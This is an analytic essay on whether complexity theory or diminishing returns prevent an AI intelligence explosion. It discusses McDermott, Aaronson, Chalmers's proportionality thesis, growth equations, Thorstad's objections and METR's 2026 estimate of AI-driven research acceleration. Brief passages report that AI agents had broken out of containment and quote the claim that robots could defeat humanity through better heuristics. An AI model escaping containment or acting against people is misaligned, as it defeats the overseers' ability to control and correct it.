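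McDermott contributed *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012) to the symposium on Chalmers's article. The journal printed a faulty draft after a misunderstanding between him and the editors, and he put a corrected version on his website. He makes his boldest claim in a separate manuscript, *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), where he asserts that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP, that is, unless solutions that are quick to check are always quick to find.

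### McDermott's theorem

The theorem concerns NP-complete problems, and the standard example is satisfiability. Given a list of clauses such as "x or y" and "not x or z", the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, Cook (1971) showed in effect that every problem in NP translates into satisfiability.

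Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute describe McDermott's definition in their reply to him. An extendible method improves a program again and again. After k improvements, the program must solve, in polynomial time, every solvable instance of an NP-complete problem up to a certain size, and that size grows as a polynomial in k. Suppose for simplicity that the size is k itself. We can then solve any satisfiability problem of length n:

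1. Apply the method n times.
2. Run the resulting program on the problem until its time limit.
3. If it finds values for the variables, check that they work. If it finds none, there are none, because the program solves every solvable instance of this length.

If each improvement is quick, the whole procedure takes polynomial time, so P = NP. The proof needs this condition because a method that could spend exponential time on each improvement could work out all the answers of length n in advance and store them in the next program as a table.

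The theorem holds for McDermott's definition, and the dispute is about whether an intelligence explosion needs a method that meets that definition. Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P and NP probably differ, but replied that an explosion only requires programs that improve until they vastly outperform humans, and that humans can't solve every instance of an NP-complete problem either. Muehlhauser sent this reply to McDermott and reported that McDermott agreed with it.

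McDermott had also complained that Chalmers never showed that any existing method was extendible enough. Chalmers answered that his argument needs very little extension. One method has to take people from AI to AI+, and for that, he wrote, "small finite extendibility is enough". The more intelligent systems would then think of new methods. This is a good answer to a theorem about unlimited extension, although somebody still has to show that a method extends even that far. (McDermott's further worry, that each gain might be smaller than the last, does not depend on P and NP.)

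### Easy instances of a hard problem

Muehlhauser and Salamon's reply relies on the difference between a class of problems and its members. Take a hundred variables and the clauses

$$x_1,\quad (\neg x_1 \lor x_2),\quad (\neg x_2 \lor x_3),\quad \dots,\quad (\neg x_{99} \lor x_{100}),$$

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". There are about $10^{30}$ ways to set the variables, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all. But the first clause makes $x_1$ true, so the second makes $x_2$ true, and so on down the line. A hundred short steps solve the problem. If we add the clause $\neg x_{100}$, the same steps show that there is no solution.

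A fast method can solve satisfiability whenever no clause has more than two terms. The general problem is still NP-complete, because NP-completeness describes the whole class of instances. If P ≠ NP, every fast program fails on some instances, but we can't infer that any particular instance is hard.

Sometimes a problem is hard only because of the method used to solve it. Aaronson's 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* considers the task of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes, with no two sharing. This can easily be written as a satisfiability problem, with a variable for each pigeon in each hole. People see immediately that it can't be done, because there are more pigeons than holes. The satisfiability programs of the time would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps, and researchers had proved that large classes of algorithms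 cannot avoid this. A program that also counted the pigeons and the holes would finish as quickly as a person. Finding the right idea for a problem is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, and P ≠ NP implies only that no fast program will find one every time.

In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, a blog post from about the same time, however, Aaronson wrote that it is almost certainly possible to generate satisfiability problems that are nearly all hard, and that modern cryptography depends on this. He thought people often avoid hard instances without noticing, for instance by looking for a solution that is better than their competitors' rather than the best one, but tend to run into them when they insist on the best. A superintelligence might therefore be no better than anyone else at breaking a well-designed cipher. Complexity would prevent an intelligence explosion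 only if improving an AI system were like breaking a cipher, and McDermott's theorem gives no reason to think it is.

### Would more intelligence make much difference?

An opponent could accept all this and still argue that greater intelligence achieves very little. If valuable problems get steeply harder as they grow, a far more capable machine will solve only slightly larger ones. The writer Ramez Naam made this argument in a blog post, with computational chemistry as his example. He wrote that computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules was still hard. The online essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes him and answers the argument premise by premise. The AI researcher Toby Walsh also included complexity in his 2016 list of reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises.

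If a program needs $2^n$ steps to solve a problem with $n$ variables, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more variables in the same time, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. Yampolskiy (2015) concluded in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that if P ≠ NP, some classes of problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that better approximations will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence.

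That conclusion does not follow. A cleverer method might need $1.3^n$ steps, which is still exponential and so consistent with P ≠ NP. In the time the old program took to handle 100 variables, the new one could handle 264. The old program could handle only 120 in that time, even on the million-fold faster computer, so in this example the new method helps much more than the faster hardware.

Approximate solutions can also be very good. The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and solving it exactly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that researchers have nevertheless solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

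Complexity theory also limits how well fast programs can approximate the best solution. One of the main results about these limits is the Unique Games Conjecture, for which OpenAI released an AI proof in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. One is dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. But this limit again concerns the worst case. On an ordinary network, a fast program may get much closer to the maximum without being able to guarantee it.

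The objection also assumes that solving slightly larger problems has only slight consequences. Chess on boards of unlimited size is computationally hard, yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov by looking somewhat further ahead and judging positions well enough. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson, who writes that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems in polynomial time if their heuristics, though still imperfect, were better than the ones people got from evolution.

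Chalmers gave a more extreme example in his reply to McDermott. Even if human methods are already close to the best possible, a machine might achieve in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, purely through speed and numbers. Chalmers thought such a machine would be about as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. That comparison is disputable, but a limit on algorithms would not prevent anyone from building the machine. Its speed would have to come from hardware, which is limited by physics.

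### A complexity theorist's doubts

Scott Aaronson was sceptical about superintelligence and gave five reasons in *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), a blog post about Kurzweil's book. None of the five is a theorem, although he would have been a likely person to give a good reason from complexity theory if there were one.

His main reason came from his work as a theorist. He was used to problems that he could state perfectly but had no idea how to solve, and he had learned to look for an easier question that needed answering first. He treated "How can we build a human-level AI?" the same way. He also thought that people might discover on the way to a distant goal that it was the wrong one, and that enough others were already working on the subject. His fourth reason was the doomsday argument, which he took as a warning not to assume that humanity is at the very start of a long and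 glorious history. The fifth was his own experience of AI research at Cornell. He had learned from Bart Selman, who later co-chaired the AAAI panel, and had programmed for the university's robot football team, which taught him a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. If forced to guess, he expected human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia".

Aaronson accepted that a singularity was compatible with the known laws of physics. He rejected the idea that machines could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs, since people could in principle follow the machines' history in extreme slow motion. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation in the same sense, but no such ant will ever exist.

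Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that when aircraft and atomic energy were five years away, they still looked fifty years away or impossible. A commenter on *Aaronson on Singularity*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, complained that Aaronson's figure of centuries or millennia had no justification. That is a little harsh, since Aaronson had called it a guess and allowed for surprises. But Yudkowsky was right that not knowing how to solve a problem is poor evidence about when someone will solve it.

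Aaronson's 2011 essay deals with complexity directly. He asks what it could mean to say that no computer can pass a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or machine and tries to tell which it is. He assumes that two people will never exchange more than $10^{20}$ bits before each is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table of replies like the one Block imagined, covering every conversation up to that length, would be far too big for the observable universe, but it would be finite, so a program that passes the test exists in the mathematical sense.

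Anyone who thinks computers can't pass the Turing test must therefore make a claim about resources, for example that every successful program needs time or memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this and little hope of proving it, since nobody could even prove P ≠ NP.

Aaronson considered whether people might be able to solve NP-complete problems efficiently even if computers can't, and found excellent reasons to think not. If they could, they could presumably also factor enormous numbers, which computers already do better than people. He explained that when complexity theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean that it seems at least as hard for people as for machines. In the blog post on the P versus NP poll, he called it a common misunderstanding that P ≠ NP would stop computers from replacing mathematicians.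 He said it would only mean that computers, once they overtake us, would have no general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery, just as people have none now.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

The lookup table also leaves open the possibility that an efficient program that behaves like a person exists but would take exponential resources to find. Aaronson credits this idea in a footnote to the mathematician Gil Kalai. In 2024, Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claimed in *Computational Brain & Behavior* to have proved something very close to this, that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. If they are right, scaling up machine learning could not produce AI, let alone AI+.

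Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof and argues that it fails. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with what people did in them. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves acceptably in new situations. The standard is low, since the program only has to do slightly better than choosing at random. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

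1. Suppose she has a fast learning method that can do this.
2. Consider a different set of examples, each pairing an input x with a label y that is 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts y perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.
3. Give these examples to the learning method and test the program it produces. If the program beats the coin, the first case holds, and otherwise the second.
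4. Shuichi Hirahara had shown that telling these two cases apart is intractable. So there is no such learning method.

Guerzhoy finds the flaw between the first two steps. The engineer needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof applies that method to examples from any source that a program can sample quickly. Some of those sources are designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which researchers had known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability problem intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete, when that problem might have only two terms in each clause and so be quick to solve.

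He also shows that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. If we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012, no step of the proof changes. The proof would even imply that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow algorithms, so examples of human behaviour might include some as unpredictable as a cipher. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that learning may become much easier if the examples include their working. If the examples leave out the working or a secret key, the task may be impossible, but failing at it hardly shows that a machine isn't human-like. A real proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and account for the assumptions built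 into each learning method. For instance, neural networks for images learn well from natural photographs because their design suits the structure of photographs.

Language models are strong evidence that learning human behaviour is feasible, though Guerzhoy does not claim to prove it. They learn from human writing and predict it far better than chance. For conversation, at least, they meet the low standard that van Rooij and colleagues set.

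### Is finding proofs inherently hard?

Mathematics seems a better place to look for an obstacle, because its connection with P and NP is exact. Gödel described this connection in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson's essay quotes. A computer can determine whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols in a given formal system by checking every text up to that length, but for a thousand symbols this would take longer than the universe will last. Gödel asked whether there might be a much faster way. If a machine needed only about $n$ or $n^2$ steps, he wrote, it could completely replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. If P = NP, a much faster method does exist, but the number of steps could grow as a power of $n$ much larger than 2.

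Dean and Naibo (2024) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that settling open questions is inherently difficult for any computational system, and that advances in AI would not radically change this. They treated mathematical research as one general problem, that of deciding whether a given sentence follows from the axioms. No program can do this for every sentence, and they took the problem's position in the hierarchies of computability and complexity theory as a measure of the difficulty that mathematicians actually face.

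They had to explain why computers had already settled some open questions, and they discussed three cases. One concerned Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. The question was whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. In 2016 a satisfiability program showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The other two cases were a 1997 proof about a system of algebra and a 2024 result, produced partly by a language model, about how large certain sets of points can be.

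Dean and Naibo argued that the computer had used brute force in all three cases, meaning a refined way of generating candidates and testing them. All three results also belong to $\Sigma_1$, the class of "there is an $x$" statements in the arithmetical hierarchy. The colouring result, for example, amounts to "there is a number N such that no colouring of the numbers up to N works". A program that keeps trying larger values of N will eventually reach 7,825. Dean and Naibo concluded that current and foreseeable results of this sort do not count against their thesis.

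The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026, has a different form. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to the statement that for every whole number $n \ge 1$,

$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n}\ln H_n,$$

where $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the numbers that divide $n$, and $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. For $n = 12$ the divisors add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3. This is a statement about every $n$, which puts it in $\Pi_1$, so a search through the numbers could have refuted it but never confirmed it.

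Dean and Naibo could reply that a proof is a finite text, so "there is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" is a $\Sigma_1$ statement, and the AI found that text by searching. But the same is true of every provable theorem, so the class would no longer distinguish easy results from hard ones. Calling the search brute force doesn't help much either. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody finds a text that long by trying possibilities blindly. If brute force includes generating promising ideas and testing them, mathematicians use it too. Dean and Naibo list the meaning of "brute force" among the questions that need more work.

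The Riemann hypothesis was one of several successes. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and the computing alone cost at least 15 million dollars. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumours of the proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, complained that the AI's paper was impossible to read without AI help. She also found in it a completely new code with a strange recursive construction, which she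 called "alien craziness". The code seems to be more than a refined version of a known search.

Some of the October results bear more directly on self-improvement because they are faster algorithms. One multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices in about $n^{9/4}$ steps, down from the previous record of about $n^{2.37}$. Most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication. For $n = 10{,}000$, the new exponent would save a factor of about three if everything else were equal, but these formulas leave out constant factors, which may be large enough to make the method useless in practice. So the result is evidence that AI can find better algorithms, but it does not yet show that they improve AI.

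In November AI also settled two questions in complexity theory. On the 8th, Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that an AI had proved a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The conjecture rules out a kind of quantum speed-up that would work on most inputs. On the 23rd, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that theorists had treated as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s.

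VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Larger grids have more terms, but the permanent still differs only in having plus signs throughout. One can calculate the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows polynomially with the size $n$ of the grid. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about $e^{(\log n)^{4/3}}$ operations, ignoring a constant in the exponent, while OpenAI's gives 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial such as $n^{10}$ equals $e^{10 \log n}$, so either bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. Neither bound is exponential, whereas the best known method takes about $2^n$ operations.

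Dean and Naibo are still right that no program can settle every mathematical question, but the difficulty of the general problem turned out to be a poor guide to how hard AI would find the questions mathematicians care about. Aaronson had suggested a reason in 2011, when discussing how people manage to do mathematics. They mostly ask questions that arise within a body of theory, rather than arbitrary ones such as whether a randomly chosen program stops. For reasons Aaronson found mysterious, they can very often answer these questions. Fermat's Last Theorem looked arbitrary to Gauss, but in the 1980s mathematicians connected it to the theory of elliptic curves, and they proved it about a decade later. The Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number $n$ by $3n+1$ always leads to 1, had few such connections, and mathematicians had made little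 progress on it. An AI that learns from existing mathematics can use such connections too.

Aaronson wrote in November that P versus NP was now the "Final Boss" of the mathematics people have cared about. An AI could prove P ≠ NP without contradiction, even though the theorem would also apply to the AI.

Aaronson had already changed his mind about superintelligence. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), a blog post from September, he recalled that twenty years earlier he and other sceptical computer scientists would have said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize problems. He wrote that both had now happened, so Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and he himself had been wrong. He could say this without giving up any view about complexity. In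 2011 he had been almost certain that P ≠ NP, but he had based his forecast of centuries or millennia on how far AI research seemed to have to go.

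## Do gains in intelligence shrink as machines improve themselves?

Separately from his theorem about P and NP, McDermott worried that each new machine would improve on its designer by less than the previous machine had, until the gains became negligible. Machines might then surpass people without ever getting far beyond them. Chalmers's argument rules this out only if the proportionality thesis is true.

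### What the thesis requires

Informally, the thesis is that a gain of δ in a designer's intelligence yields a gain of δ in the intelligence of what it can design. Chalmers also gave an exact version in terms of ratios. Write $G(x)$ for the intelligence of a system $x$, and $G'(x)$ for the intelligence of the best system that $x$ could design. The thesis is that whenever $a$ is more intelligent than $b$,

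$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}.$$

An explosion also requires that people can design something more intelligent than themselves. If they can build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are, that machine can design one at least 10% better than their best, which is at least 21% above the human level. The next is at least 33% above it. But if people could only design systems 10% less intelligent than themselves, then under the same thesis, each generation would be less intelligent than the last.

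The thesis has to hold for only one suitable class of machines, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers had little evidence that gains in intelligence would not shrink as machines improve themselves. He pointed out that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes two criticisms of this example, and both seem right. The first is that it is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. The second is that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example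 doesn't connect intelligence with design ability in the way Chalmers's thesis needs.

In his reply to the commentators, Chalmers passed on a parody of Good's argument that a teacher had suggested to him at a talk in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers said that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the human brain probably limits how far the process could go. Because the parody has the same form as Good's argument, Good's argument needs a reason to think designing machines is different from teaching.

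Chalmers was disappointed that no commentator concentrated on the thesis, because he had no decisive argument for it and thought the success of his whole case might depend on it. Most of the sceptics had instead questioned whether machines could match people at all.

### When shrinking gains reach a limit

As Chalmers quotes him, McDermott wrote that a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". If the first gain is $a$ and each later gain is a fixed fraction $k$ of the one before, the total is

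$$a + ak + ak^2 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-k}.$$

Gains that halve each time add up to less than twice the first gain, however many generations there are. Chalmers had considered a similar case, in which a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement, then 2.5%, and so on. Together these compound to about 21%, far short of superintelligence.

Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition requiring each machine in Chalmers's series to exceed its designer by at least δ, and that steps of at least a fixed size cannot approach a limit. This is correct, but McDermott can still say that at some point no machine will be able to build a successor that is better by δ, so the series will stop. Chalmers accepted that one could question the premise in this way.

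The size of $k$ also matters greatly. If each gain is 99% of the one before, the total is a hundred times the first gain. A first step worth 10% of human intelligence would then give a limit of eleven times the human level. Gains can even shrink forever while their total grows without limit. The series $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \dots$ eventually passes every number, although it takes 12,367 terms to pass ten. To rule out superintelligence, McDermott needed to show that gains shrink quickly, and the mathematics alone gives no reason to expect this.

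Chalmers also expected more intelligent machines to find new methods when the old ones stopped producing improvements. He contrasted "hill-climbing", or making small improvements until none helps any more, with "hill-leaping", or spotting a quite different design and switching to it. Engineers did something like hill-leaping when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. How often a designer can find such a leap is an open question.

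### Three kinds of growth

The proportionality thesis concerns the size of each step and leaves out how long a step takes. A simple equation covers both. Let $I$ be the intelligence of the machines doing the research, with $I = 1$ for the human level, and suppose that

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^p.$$

The exponent $p$ measures how strongly intelligence speeds up its own growth. If time is measured in years, the equation means that machines at the human level improve at a rate of one human level per year. The year is only an illustrative unit.

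| $p$ | Intelligence after $t$ years | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 1,000 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1+t$ | 9 | 999 | never |
| ½ | $(1+t/2)^2$ | 4.3 | 61 | never |
| 1 | $e^t$ | 2.3 | 6.9 | never |
| 1½ | $1/(1-t/2)^2$ | 1.4 | 1.94 | after 2 years |
| 2 | $1/(1-t)$ | 0.9 | 0.999 | after 1 year |

Growth is slower than exponential when $p$ is below 1 and exponential when $p$ is 1. When $p$ is above 1, intelligence reaches infinity after $1/(p-1)$ years. If each generation improves on the last by the same percentage and takes the same time to build, $p$ is 1. If more intelligent machines also build their successors proportionately faster, $p$ is 2, as in Solomonoff's model, where the research community grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size.

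Diminishing returns do not necessarily limit how intelligent a machine can become. With $p = ½$, doubling a machine's intelligence makes it improve only about 1.4 times as fast, but it still exceeds a thousand times the human level within a lifetime.

The kind of growth is also difficult to identify early on. After two years, exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give intelligence levels of 6.2, 7.4 and 9.3. After ten years they give about 1,000, about 22,000 and infinity.

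The value of $p$ also depends on how we measure intelligence. If we replace $I$ by its logarithm, exponential growth becomes steady, linear growth. Chalmers knew that rescaling could make his thesis true or false, and he asked for a measure that fits our ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent. Those judgements are too loose to settle the value of $p$. Growth that reaches infinity on a particular date depends less on the scale, because its logarithm reaches infinity on the same date.

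### Evidence of slowing down

Several critics thought that history already showed diminishing returns. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *Technology Review*. They argued that human-level software requires a scientific understanding of the mind, and that such research meets a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Kurzweil replied that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because the part of the genome that describes it compresses to some tens of millions of bytes. This reply is weak, since a short description can be very hard to understand. But the later success of deep learning counts against Allen and Greaves, because engineers trained capable systems without first understanding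 the mind. Their argument is also more about how long it takes to build AI than about what happens once AI joins in the research.

In *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti accepted that human-like AI was possible but denied that surpassing people would then be easy. They thought the recent history of neuroscience and AI suggested otherwise. Neural networks were just beginning to improve quickly when they wrote, so their reading of the trend soon looked out of date.

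Modis's chapter in the same book was about curves. He argued that growth in nature only ever looks exponential for a while, before it flattens into an S-shaped or logistic curve. The simplest equation for this is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\left(1-\frac{I}{K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the ceiling. The logistic curve always lies below the exponential that it resembles at first, by a fraction equal to $I/K$. When the shortfall reaches 10%, the quantity has therefore already reached a tenth of its ceiling. Modis concluded that once growth starts to bend, only about a tenfold increase remains.

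World population shows how growth that once looked explosive can slow. Thorstad mentions a well-known model from 1960 in which the number of people reached infinity in 2026. The actual number this year is a little over eight billion, and the United Nations has projected that it will level off at about eleven billion. But the logistic equation gives no estimate of the ceiling, $K$, until the curve starts to bend. Before then, $K$ might be ten times the present level or ten billion times. Kurzweil could also reply with his 2001 argument that each technology follows an S-curve and that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens. Whether a new technology will always arrive in time is the same question as whether designers can keep hill-leaping.

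### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quoted Chalmers's remark that the proportionality thesis was the key issue, and tried to turn it into a research problem by asking what return a machine gets when it invests its intelligence in making itself more intelligent. He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If $k$ is ½, one neutron leads to half a neutron, then a quarter, and the reaction dies out after a total of two neutrons, counting the first, just like gains that halve each time. If $k$ is above 1, the reaction grows.

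Fermi's reactor had a $k$ of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. The doubling took that long because a few of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a $k$ of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time between generations can therefore matter as much as the size of the gain. Yudkowsky did not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. He noted the important difference that an intelligent system can look for ways around an obstacle.

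He set out three positions. On the first, $k$ is well below 1 and the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that an amount of thinking $w$ improves a machine only by $\log(w)$, because most problems get exponentially harder. If $w$ is a million, the improvement is 13.8, using the natural logarithm. Reinvesting that improvement increases it by only about 0.00001, and further rounds add even less. Millions of artificial von Neumanns would then achieve only slightly more than one would.

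Yudkowsky called the case where $k$ is slightly above 1 "intelligence combustion". The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially. In that case, AI would gradually raise the growth rate, perhaps until the economy doubled in somewhere between a month and a year, as Hanson had predicted. Each machine would contribute only a small part of the growth.

Yudkowsky expected $k$ to be far above 1. His main evidence was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggested that improvements in the brain had not become exponentially harder. He also argued that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could buy more hardware or rewrite its own program. If so, human history gives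 too low an estimate of what self-improvement can do.

The evolutionary evidence is suggestive but limited to a few steps in one lineage, with no agreed measure of how much intelligence each step added. Yudkowsky admitted that his summary of it was greatly oversimplified. It also concerns natural selection, and the difficulties of engineering may be quite different. His argument about hardware is better, but it shows that machines have more ways to reinvest, not how much each one yields. He presented the subject as an open problem and asked researchers to express their assumptions as curves that evidence could contradict.

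### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote down such a curve. He took the rate of improvement to be design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the amount of effort that the next unit of improvement requires. In his main example, a constant effort by people doubles a machine's intelligence every 18 months. Let $I = 1$ at the point where the machine does as much of the design work as everyone else together. Then

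$$\frac{dI}{dt} = a(1+I)I, \qquad a = \frac{\ln 2}{18\text{ months}}.$$

The 1 in brackets stands for the people's effort and the $I$ beside it for the machine's. The $I$ outside the brackets means that each unit of effort achieves more as the machine improves. Thorstad reports that under this equation intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months. Without the $I$ outside the brackets, growth would only be exponential.

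Thorstad argues that the same research effort achieves less over time. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity with more people and money. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A better angler would still face the harder fish that remain, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the problem.

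The chip figures actually suggest that falling productivity is compatible with an explosion. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, which is about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore bought roughly five doublings of the result. Transistors cannot do research, but if better AI software does, the comparison that matters is between these two kinds of doubling. Let $r$ be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far, $E$, doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, and better software makes them proportionately more productive, then with suitable units

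$$\frac{dE}{dt} = E^r.$$

The growth equation applies here too, with $r$ as the exponent. Growth can be faster than exponential even if returns per unit of effort fall, provided that $r$ is above 1. In drug research, $r$ would be far below 1, since forty times as much money bought about the same number of new drugs.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that $r$ for AI software is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of about 1.2. The range includes values at which progress fizzles out and values at which it leads to an intelligence explosion, so the estimate does not settle the question, but it does not support the view that rapidly diminishing returns are the default.

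Bottlenecks may be a better argument for shrinking gains. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Making chips requires mines, factories and power stations, and machines can't improve all of these quickly. Chips also face physical limits, since some of their transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

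Thorstad's last argument is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player 400 points ahead has ten-to-one odds of winning, and a player 800 points ahead has hundred-to-one odds. A steady gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks advocates to specify a measure of intelligence. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and few people would accept that.

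Thorstad concludes that such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than Chalmers or Bostrom provided. This criticism is fair to Bostrom's figure of 18 months but less fair to Chalmers, who allowed decades. Thorstad himself calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years.

### Measuring the speed-up

Thorstad, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had to argue from evolution, drugs and chips because no AI was yet doing much AI research. In 2026 researchers could examine a case directly, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's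 models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the benchmarks have clear right answers, which many real tasks lack. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

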